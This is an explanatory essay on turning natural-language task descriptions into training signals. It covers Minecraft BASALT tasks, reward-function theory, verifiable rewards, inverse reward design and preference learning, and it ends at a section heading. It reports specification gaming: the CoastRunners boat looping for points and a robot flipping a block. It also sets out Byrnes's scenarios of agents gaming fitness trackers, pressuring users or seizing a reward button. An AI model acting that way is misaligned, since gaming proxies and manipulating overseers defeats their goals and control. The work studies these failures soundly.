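# Specifying real-world AI tasks in natural language instead of reward functions

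## What it takes to turn a described task into one a machine can learn

Task specification is the step in building an AI system at which people decide what the system should do. People can usually specify a task to each other in ordinary language. For example, a manager describes a job in a paragraph, and whoever takes it on fills in the rest from experience and asks when in doubt. Many machine learning methods cannot start from such a description. They need a training signal, which is information used to adjust the system. In one large family of methods, that signal is a number that rises as the work gets better. Few of the jobs that people describe come with such a number. Researchers have studied how to supply one, or how to manage without it, since well before language models could follow written instructions.

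### Policy, environment and reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers call the system an agent. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, a factory floor or a computer desktop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the reward is a single number that defines the agent's goal.

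The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Training runs the loop over and over and shifts the policy toward actions that brought more reward. In roughly the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

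or, in words, to maximise expected total reward. Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the last step of the attempt. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, which the formula needs because chance affects both the environment and the agent's choices.

The task description does not appear in this expression, so the designer's intent affects training only through $R$. If $R$ gives the same total reward to a beautiful waterfall and a muddy trickle, training favors neither, even if the designer wanted the waterfall.

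### Four tasks without a score

In 2021, researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, ran a competition on this difficulty called the MineRL Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, or BASALT. It was set in Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a world of blocks and build what they like. The organizers picked four tasks for which they expected reward functions to be hard to write (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*). Entrants received a short English description of each task and a simulated world that returned no reward, and people who had read the same description judged the results.

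In the cave task, the agent had to "search for a cave" and end the attempt once inside one. The waterfall task was to "build a beautiful waterfall", then take a scenic picture of it. For the animal pen task, the agent started in a village and had to build a pen next to one of the houses, with "two of the same kind of animal" inside. The last task was to build a new house "in the style of the village". *BuildVillageHouse*, the task page on AIcrowd, the site that hosted the competition, also required the house to be "in an appropriate location" and the agent to build it without harming the village.

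Minecraft suited the purpose because playing the game reveals so little about the goal. A player who ignores waterfalls, for example, suffers no penalty. In many Atari games, by contrast, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies. Shah and colleagues point out in the proposal that this is why even agents driven purely by curiosity, without any reward, tend to reach high scores there.

Some Minecraft tasks have a natural score. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that grew out of the competition, added a fifth task, obtaining a diamond shovel. A program can score it by rewarding the agent each time it acquires the next item on the way to the shovel. So the other four tasks are hard to score because of what the organisers asked for, and similar requests would be hard to score in any other setting.

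### Three rewards for a waterfall

In the waterfall task, the agent carries two buckets of water, a stone pickaxe, a stone shovel and 20 blocks of cobblestone, according to AIcrowd's *MakeWaterfall*. Minecraft has no camera, so the agent "takes the picture" by throwing a snowball while facing the waterfall, and the throw ends the attempt. Suppose a designer tries to train an agent for this task by reinforcement learning, using the obvious rewards.

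A natural first attempt is to give one point for each bucket of water emptied. Two buckets of water give a Minecraft player an endless supply, so the player earns the most by standing in one spot, pouring and refilling until time runs out. Capping the reward at one point stops the loop, but then a puddle on flat ground earns the full reward.

Rewarding the height of the fall comes closer, since puddles now score nothing. But the agent can stack its cobblestone into a pillar at the edge of the highest cliff it can reach and tip the water off the top. This makes a very tall, bare column of water, perhaps in a ravine where no camera angle shows it. A lower fall over terraced rock would score less, even though any visitor would prefer it. The designer also needs a way to measure the height, and the competition's rules barred entrants from reading block positions out of the game's internals because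 the real world offers no such readout.

The remaining option is to reward the picture, which the agent takes by throwing a snowball. An agent that earns a point for the throw will throw on the first step and finish. Requiring water in the frame is not enough, because Minecraft's mountains have natural waterfalls. Shah and colleagues report that the organisers' simple starter agent, trained to copy recordings of human players, learned to go near waterfalls but typically did not create any. A reward for water in the final frame could have given this agent the full reward.

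A careful designer would require that the agent poured the water itself, that the fall exceeds some height, and that the last frame shows it. This reward is much better, but it still doesn't measure beauty. The 2022 edition of the competition gives evidence of how much that matters, because judges answered separate questions about each pair of videos. They recorded whether each player had made a waterfall and had ended the video looking at it, then compared the players on efficiency of movement, choice of location, quality of the picture and resemblance to a human. Milani and colleagues found that one team's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players but struggled on every other question, including location and picture. A "waterfall exists" reward would therefore have missed most of what separated the agent from a person. The result does not show an agent exploiting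 such a reward, because nobody had trained this agent on one.

### The gap of meaning and the gap of measurement

Turning the organisers' sentence into a usable reward involves two separate problems. The first is working out what outcome the organisers mean by their words (the gap of meaning). The second is scoring each attempt numerically against that outcome (the gap of measurement).

The gap of meaning exists because descriptions are underspecified, which means they omit or leave ambiguous something that decides whether the result is right. The competition's texts show this, because the organisers kept lengthening them. In 2021 the pen had to contain two animals of the same kind. In the later documentation of MineRL, the software through which agents play the game, the pen also needs at least one gate for players to go in and out, it may hold only one type of animal, and the builder may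 kill any strays that wander in. The organisers also banned digging down from the surface in the cave task. When they hired people to record examples of house-building, they explained that "in the style of the village" did not mean an exact copy and that they were more interested in slight deviations. Each addition settles a question that sensible readers of the shorter text could have answered differently.

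None of these additions makes the task easier to score. A program that has only the picture on the screen must still recognise a pen, a gate and a cow. The cave task is the clearest example of a task that is hard to score but hardly ambiguous, since most people agree on what being inside a cave means. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they chose such concepts deliberately because a program cannot easily identify them. A task can also be ambiguous but easy to score. "Sort these people by name" could mean by first name or by surname, and a few lines of code can check either.

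The gap in meaning and the gap in measurement need different remedies. A fuller description, or a question back to the person who gave the task, can narrow the gap in meaning. The gap in measurement calls for a better instrument, whether that is a program, a person or another model.

Everyday requests can also leave out part of what a person means, and adding more words doesn't always fix this. Shah and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy her a diamond necklace without realising that the purchase would leave her unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm. Nobody can list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hold off, so even a very long instruction would leave some out.

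Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about practical tasks in general. In their view, written descriptions usually define such tasks poorly, and there is no reward signal until a human designer supplies one. Their paper, *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describes the entry that won the 2021 competition. The competition's organisers also say on its AIcrowd page that designing a reward is often quite challenging, even for someone who can say in words what they want.

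### Why most work has no number attached

A program can determine who won a game of Go or StarCraft. In most tasks that people describe to one another, including the village house task, success becomes clear late, and people have to judge it by considering several qualities together.

People can judge the style of a house only after it is built. The players who recorded examples for Milani and colleagues took an average of about six and a half minutes per house, and the recorder logged 20 actions a second. A single judgment at the end therefore covers nearly 8,000 actions, without showing which of them made the house good or bad.

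Judges of the house task compared the two players on many criteria: location, whether the structure looked like a house at all, stray blocks, choice of building material, match with the village, looks and human-likeness. They separately noted any harm to the village. No description specifies how much better a location must be to make up for an uglier house. Written work presents the same problem. In the competition proposal, Shah and colleagues observe that the quality of an article's summary depends on which details matter most, and that this varies too much with context for anyone to formalise.

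Human judgement is also expensive. The 2022 evaluation took 3,049 comparisons, 273 hours of labour and $14,849, or just under $5 a comparison. At that rate, one judgement for each of 100,000 training attempts, which is not many in reinforcement learning, would cost nearly half a million dollars. The judges only said which of two videos was better, rather than scoring each attempt. A rating system then turned their answers into scores, and Shah and colleagues caution that such scores have no meaning outside the group of agents compared.

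Without a reward function, researchers also find it hard to judge whether a change to the training code helped, because they can't rerun it and see whether the score went up. Shah and colleagues list this difficulty among the likely reasons their competition drew fewer entrants than its sister contest, which had rewards.

### When the number is there and is wrong

Designers usually use a proxy, a measure that is easy to compute and seems to correlate with what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, gives the best-known example of how a proxy can fail. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that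 the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never needed to finish, and it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

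When a system raises the proxy without achieving what people wanted, or while damaging it, researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, designers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which lifted that face without any stacking.

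Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. A weak algorithm might never have discovered the lagoon and might have gone clumsily round the course instead, whereas a strong one finds the loophole. Errors in a reward can therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

OpenAI's researchers hadn't written a careless formula either. They used the game's existing score, which works well enough for human players because they mostly want to finish the race anyway. Shah and colleagues trace the problem to how training uses a reward function. Training treats the function as a complete definition of what is best in every situation, including ones nobody thought about, such as the lagoon. In their view, the function is evidence of what the designers want, and it may be flawed or incomplete. A reward is then one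 of several ways to tell a machine about a goal, and designers have to decide which of them to trust for which purposes.

Researchers have used four main methods to turn a described task into one a machine can learn. The first is to write the objective as a reward function or an automatic check. This fits Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", quoted by Abel and Herrmann (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning*, that maximising expected cumulative reward captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The second is to learn the objective from people, by collecting demonstrations of the task or judgements of which attempt is better. The third, which is more recent, is to give the description to a language or vision model and rely on its ability to interpret ordinary language, either to do the task or to score attempts at it. The fourth is to combine these methods, as Goecks and colleagues did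 in Minecraft, with people writing the parts of the task they can state exactly and a model learning or judging the rest.

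## Writing the task as a reward or an automatic check

Because a written reward function is explicit, people can read it, argue about it and test it before anyone trains a system on it. Nobody could run the same tests on a driving instructor's unwritten sense of good driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple sanity checks and ran them on reward functions for self-driving cars from other researchers' publications.

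A program also costs very little to run again. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using software to check its proofs, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). At the Minecraft competition's rate for human judges, marking that many attempts would cost nearly half a billion dollars.

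A designer can get these advantages for a described task only if a reward that matches the goal exists and the designer can find it. Theorists have closely studied whether such a reward exists.

### What a goal must be like to fit a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton's reward hypothesis is true, that is, what a goal must be like for maximising expected total reward to capture it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a matching reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

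- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
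- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is new, and it gives the reward the form that learning algorithms use. If $t$ is a step, $h$ is the history that follows it and $u$ is how good a history is, then

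$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the value of the remaining steps multiplied by a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Without the fifth condition, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that a machine or person with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

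Some ordinary requests break these conditions. Suppose a taxi operator wants the highest earnings, provided that average energy use stays within 10 units a trip. Plan A earns $10 a trip and uses 10 units. Plan B earns $15 but uses 12, so the operator prefers A. Plan C earns $5 and uses 8. If a coin toss before each trip decides between A and C, the taxi earns $7.50 and uses 9 units on average. If the toss decides between B and C, the averages are $10 and 10 units. The operator prefers the second gamble, even though it only replaces A with B and the operator prefers A to B. This violates independence, so no single reward reproduces the operator's preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that limits on an average can violate independence.

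Completeness is also doubtful for tasks like the village house, because a judge may be unable to say whether a handsome house in a bad spot is better than a plain one in a good spot. This is different from finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts people can compare and measure on a common scale.

Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the theorem's reward, but it takes the preferences as input. Someone starting from a description would first have to answer the questions that the description leaves open.

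### A simple task that no ordinary reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. They let a designer specify a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the maximum and every other policy earns less.

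Suppose an agent has to build two walls of a house in the same material, either oak or stone. It has one choice to make at each wall, and the state records only which wall it is working on. Let $o_1$ and $s_1$ be the rewards for oak and stone at the first wall, and $o_2$ and $s_2$ the rewards at the second. Whatever numbers the designer picks,

$$(o_1 + o_2) + (s_1 + s_2) = (o_1 + s_2) + (s_1 + o_2)$$

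because both sides add up the same four rewards. The left side is the total for the two matching houses, and the right side is the total for the two mismatched ones. If both matching houses earn the maximum $M$, the left side is $2M$, and so is the right. Neither mismatched house can earn more than $M$, so each earns exactly $M$. Any reward that makes both matching houses optimal therefore makes the mismatched ones optimal too. The designer could reward oak alone, but then the agent would learn that stone is wrong.

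Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They also mention "always move the same direction" on a grid, which, for the same reason, no Markov reward can express. To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. This suggests that a request like "build a house", which very different houses would satisfy, may have no Markov reward, although random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people ask for.

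The standard reply is to add memory to the state. If the state at the second wall also records the material of the first, the designer can give one point for a match and nothing for a mismatch. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel and others resolves this type of counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing such states. Another option is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of rewards can pick it out, though Bowling and colleagues note that this means giving up at least one of their conditions.

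I think the memory reply is correct, but it leaves the designer with work to do.

Building the two walls requires remembering one fact, but building a village house takes nearly 8,000 actions, and Abel and colleagues warn that rewards over whole histories become unmanageable as the histories grow. Somebody has to decide which facts matter, for instance by writing a reward machine, a small diagram of a task's stages. Abel and colleagues also prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A reward that works in one village may therefore fail in the next, whereas the organisers' sentence about the village house applies to every village.

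The village house is hard to score for a reason these results don't cover. "One point if the judges would prefer this house to a human player's" is a legitimate reward at the end of an attempt, but nobody knows how to write the program that computes it.

### Automatic checks in mathematics and programming

In some fields, people can write a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, for example by comparing its answer with a known one or by running tests. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. A language model makes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

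Automatic checks differ in what they need and in how closely they match the goal. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition mathematics, where the checker needs a stored answer. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but an answer key accepts a correct number that the model reached by bad reasoning. Tests look objective but are still a proxy for the goal, because they accept a program that breaks on every input they leave out.

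The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in 2025 that ease of checking predicts what AI will master. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. His "verifier's law" states that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
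- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks real quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond marking them right or wrong.

Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, a type of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by repeatedly guessing and checking. The village house task fits the list poorly because judges can disagree about style, and the 2022 evaluation took over five minutes of labour per comparison.

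People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing work in advance. Wei says that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that good test coverage does the same for code. Somebody who spends a day writing tests for a task described in words can then score any number of attempts. But this only helps if the preparation captures what people want. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, which is true of the parts a layperson sees but much less true of security, or of how the site performs with a million users.

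Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. A record of almost entirely checkable tasks can't show how much slower progress is on other tasks. His proposed mechanism is more convincing: fast, accurate checks allow many training steps, each providing a lot of information. He also leaves open whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and whether rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) can make more tasks checkable.

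### Letting the user's goal select the measurements

Silver and Sutton want to extend written rewards well beyond mathematics and code. They object to training on human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which tells an agent more than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

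There are many such signals, including exam results, sales, energy use and heart rate. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine them based on the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use the user's exam results. The user would also occasionally report how satisfied they are, and the system would adjust the combination in response. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the system optimises user feedback at the top level and the measured signals at the lower level. A small amount of human input could then guide a large amount of automatic learning.

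Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent could game every one of these rewards. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. A sufficiently capable agent could force the user to exercise without end, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Byrnes argues that adding user feedback doesn't help, because the agent can then gain by pressuring the user into giving good feedback. He compares the space of possible rewards to a "snake pit", because if every combination of signals leads to dangerous behaviour, even a clever method for choosing among them will choose a dangerous one. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes the difficulty to programmers writing reward functions in code, not in natural language.

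Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this. They expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when they notice colleagues gaming a target, and they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether users can still make corrections once an agent is very capable. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that reward hacking would also hold back useful abilities, so developers would have to solve it anyway. Byrnes answered that people could hold a reward button and press it only once they were sure the work had succeeded. This would make agents profitable without solving the problem, and it would work until an agent could seize the button.

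Byrnes's most alarming cases assume an agent far more powerful than the one that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners, but the paint shaker example doesn't. Silver and Sutton only sketch user-guided rewards and report no experiment on them, so there is little evidence on how often corrections would come in time. Their proposal also requires a relevant signal. Minecraft has no measure of a waterfall's beauty, so the reward would have to come from people who had looked at the waterfall.

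### How people write rewards in practice

Even when a simple correct reward exists, experts often fail to write one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in the field, most of them graduate students, design rewards for a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

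The game is played on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of one for every step without hunger and zero otherwise would have been enough, and all the available learning algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added rewards for intermediate progress, and 53 percent submitted a reward that did not encode the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

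One participant chose sensible-looking rewards of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step, or 8.4 over 28 steps. An agent that walks to the food earns 2.7 on the way if it happens not to get thirsty, earns about 10 more by eating for ten steps, and then loses 9 walking back hungry and thirsty. Its total over the same 28 steps is about 3.7.

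Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants ranked the situations by how good they seemed, as this one did. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time, which gives the total that the algorithm maximises. The participants knew exactly what the goal was and had a perfect measure of it, so their mistakes came from translating the goal into numbers, not from the gap of meaning or the gap of measurement.

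Trial and error also tied the rewards to particular algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, the same reward led to about 232,000 steps without hunger during training with one algorithm and 107 with another. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs but persisted. A designer who sees an agent fail therefore can't easily tell whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault. The study covers a single toy game and an hour of work per person, whereas professional designers have more time but face harder tasks.

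Work on self-driving cars suggests that the problem extends beyond toy games. Knox and colleagues found near-universal flaws in published driving rewards using their eight checks, and every publication they surveyed reported designing its reward by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that driving researchers still paid too little attention to reward design. Driving combines several conflicting objectives, and the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

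Better tools seem to help. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) returned to Hungry Thirsty and asked 11 practitioners to choose between reward functions on someone else's behalf. A score for how well each reward function matched that person's preferences helped most of them choose.

Researchers have also used language models to write rewards. Eureka has GPT-4 write hundreds of candidate rewards and tests them in simulation. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards from Eureka on 20 tasks for robot hands and found that 21.2 percent gave no useful learning signal. Another 10.4 percent led agents to earn high rewards while failing the task. For a second system, URDP, the figures were 12.6 and 4.7 percent. The researchers were presenting a competing method, so they had a reason to look for failures, but the failures resemble those in rewards written by people. They could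 count the failures only because each of these tasks has its own measure of success. In the waterfall task, nobody would notice a gamed reward until they watched the video.

Two methods try to turn task descriptions into rewards more systematically. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), one language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what people might want from the task, keep the objectives they can measure from the agent's observations, and write each as a short Python function. In the waterfall task, they would probably drop beauty because they couldn't measure it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also starts from a task description and builds a weighted sum of terms, but sets the weights by asking people which outcomes they prefer.

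In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a designer writes a proxy reward and an agent trains on it. People then compare examples of behaviour, and the method uses their answers to correct the reward before the next round of training.

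## Learning the objective from people

Correcting a reward after people have seen what it leads to makes sense only if the designer's formula was provisional. A group of researchers around Stuart Russell at Berkeley treats every written reward this way. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping a person as a game between a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function at the start and has to learn it from the human.

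Shah and colleagues built the Minecraft competition on the same idea. They use "feedback" for any information about what a designer intends, including a written reward, a demonstration, a comparison of two attempts and even the state in which people have left the world (an undamaged village suggests that somebody wants it undamaged). Any one of these may be flawed or incomplete, so it makes sense to collect several. They also see a use for this approach in regulation. A legislator can't define "fair" with a formula, but could require developers to train systems to match what a "reasonable person" would understand by it.

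The theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still starts from the assumption that the agent doesn't know the true reward and the designer can't write it down exactly.

### How much a written reward reveals

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) asked what a system can conclude from a reward if it treats it as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She has only lawns and dirt paths in mind, but the robot later comes across lava.

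To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose Alice's reward subtracts 1 for each cell of dirt and 3 for each cell of grass, and leaves lava at the default of 0. The direct route to the target crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, so it scores −2. The detour crosses eight cells of dirt, so it scores −8. A robot that maximizes this reward as written will take the direct route through the lava.

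Inverse reward design works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi_{\tilde r}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward Alice wrote and $r^*$ is the one she means. The route $\xi$ is what a robot following $\tilde r$ would do in the environments she had in mind, and $\beta$ is larger for a better designer. Suppose three candidates for $r^*$ agree about dirt and grass but value a cell of lava at +10, 0 and −10. Alice's environments had no lava, so the three candidates agree on the value of each route there, and the formula gives them the same probability. The 0 for lava in her reward is therefore no evidence of how she values lava, but her −3 for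 grass is evidence of how she values grass, because her environments contained it.

If the robot chooses a route by averaging the candidates, the value of lava comes out as 0 and the robot walks into the lava as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it compare each route's worst case instead. The direct route is worth −2 − 20 = −22 at worst, while the detour is worth −8 under every candidate, so the robot takes the detour.

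"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot in simulated grids. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps included 5 percent lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. In a second test, two sensors agreed during training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier with no category for lava, because the classifier may label a lava cell as the target.

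Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the caution that keeps a robot away from unfamiliar lava will also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

A bigger weakness is that the researchers chose the rewards themselves instead of having participants design them. They also assume that a reward works well at least where its designer meant to use it. The Hungry Thirsty study casts doubt on this, because one participant's sensible-looking reward made endless drinking the best policy when the food was far from the water. If the participant had designed the reward for that layout, inverse reward design would treat endless drinking as evidence of what they wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic mistakes of this kind to future work.

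One way to make the designer's job easier is to let them write a separate reward for each environment, so that each reward has to work in only one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) takes this approach, then infers a single reward that accounts for all the separate ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to the way people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Listeners interpret words as a choice the speaker made in a particular context, and the method treats a reward the same way.

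### Copying people and explaining what they do

Most people who can describe a task can't write a reward function for it, but many can perform the task. Behaviour cloning uses recordings of them doing so to train a policy that predicts the person's next action from what they saw at each moment. Long tasks suit this method because each recording supplies many training examples, nearly 8,000 in the case of someone building a house.

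A cloned policy learns what people do without learning what they are trying to achieve. In a recording of the waterfall task, the player spends most frames walking and only a few pouring water. A policy can correctly predict the player's action in nearly every frame and still fail to pour the water. This may be why the organisers' starter agent went near waterfalls but typically didn't make any. Mistakes also compound. Once the agent has fallen into a pit that every demonstrator avoided, it has no example of how to get out.

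Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find a reward that would explain them. The algorithm starts with a candidate reward, computes how an agent would behave under it, compares that behaviour with the recordings and adjusts the reward. A common version assumes that people take a route with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{total reward})$, so they usually choose good routes but sometimes make mistakes.

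If a person keeps taking a detour of six cells of dirt to avoid two cells of grass, and a cell of dirt costs 1, then a cell of grass must cost more than 3. This conclusion also applies to maps with no recorded demonstrations, where cloning can't be used because there is nothing to copy. But it is incomplete, since costs of 4 and 40 both explain what the person did. If the detour around two cells of grass took 20 cells of dirt, a robot that inferred a cost of 4 would cross the grass, while one that inferred 40 would go around.

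The two inverse methods are closely related. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that they could approximate inverse reward design by working out how a robot would behave under Alice's reward in her own environments, then running inverse reinforcement learning on that behaviour as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations.

### Learning from comparisons

People can recognise success at some tasks that most of them couldn't demonstrate, such as steering a many-jointed robot with a non-human body through a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people only to compare attempts.

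Their system ran three processes at once. The agent practised in a simulator. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, or that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict those answers, and its output served as the agent's reward. The network learned from the answers by means of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

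$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ is the total reward that the model gives to attempt $A$, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers $A$ to $B$. If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.73$$

or 73 percent. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same answer, because only the difference counts. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players predicting who will win.

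Training adjusts the reward model to make people's answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$, so a surprising answer shifts the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the predicted probability of $A$ from 73 to 71 percent and caps every prediction at 95 percent, which limits the penalty from one careless click.

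Agents trained on 700 comparisons from people nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons had more mixed results. In the most telling test, which had no reward function, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The researchers made those 900 comparisons themselves, so outsiders might have needed more.

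In the experiments with hired contractors, each contractor first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, this description affects training, because the contractor fills in what it leaves out and judges the attempts accordingly. The reward model learns from these judgements and can then score millions of attempts.

People have to keep judging the agent's behavior while it learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

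### From backflips to language models

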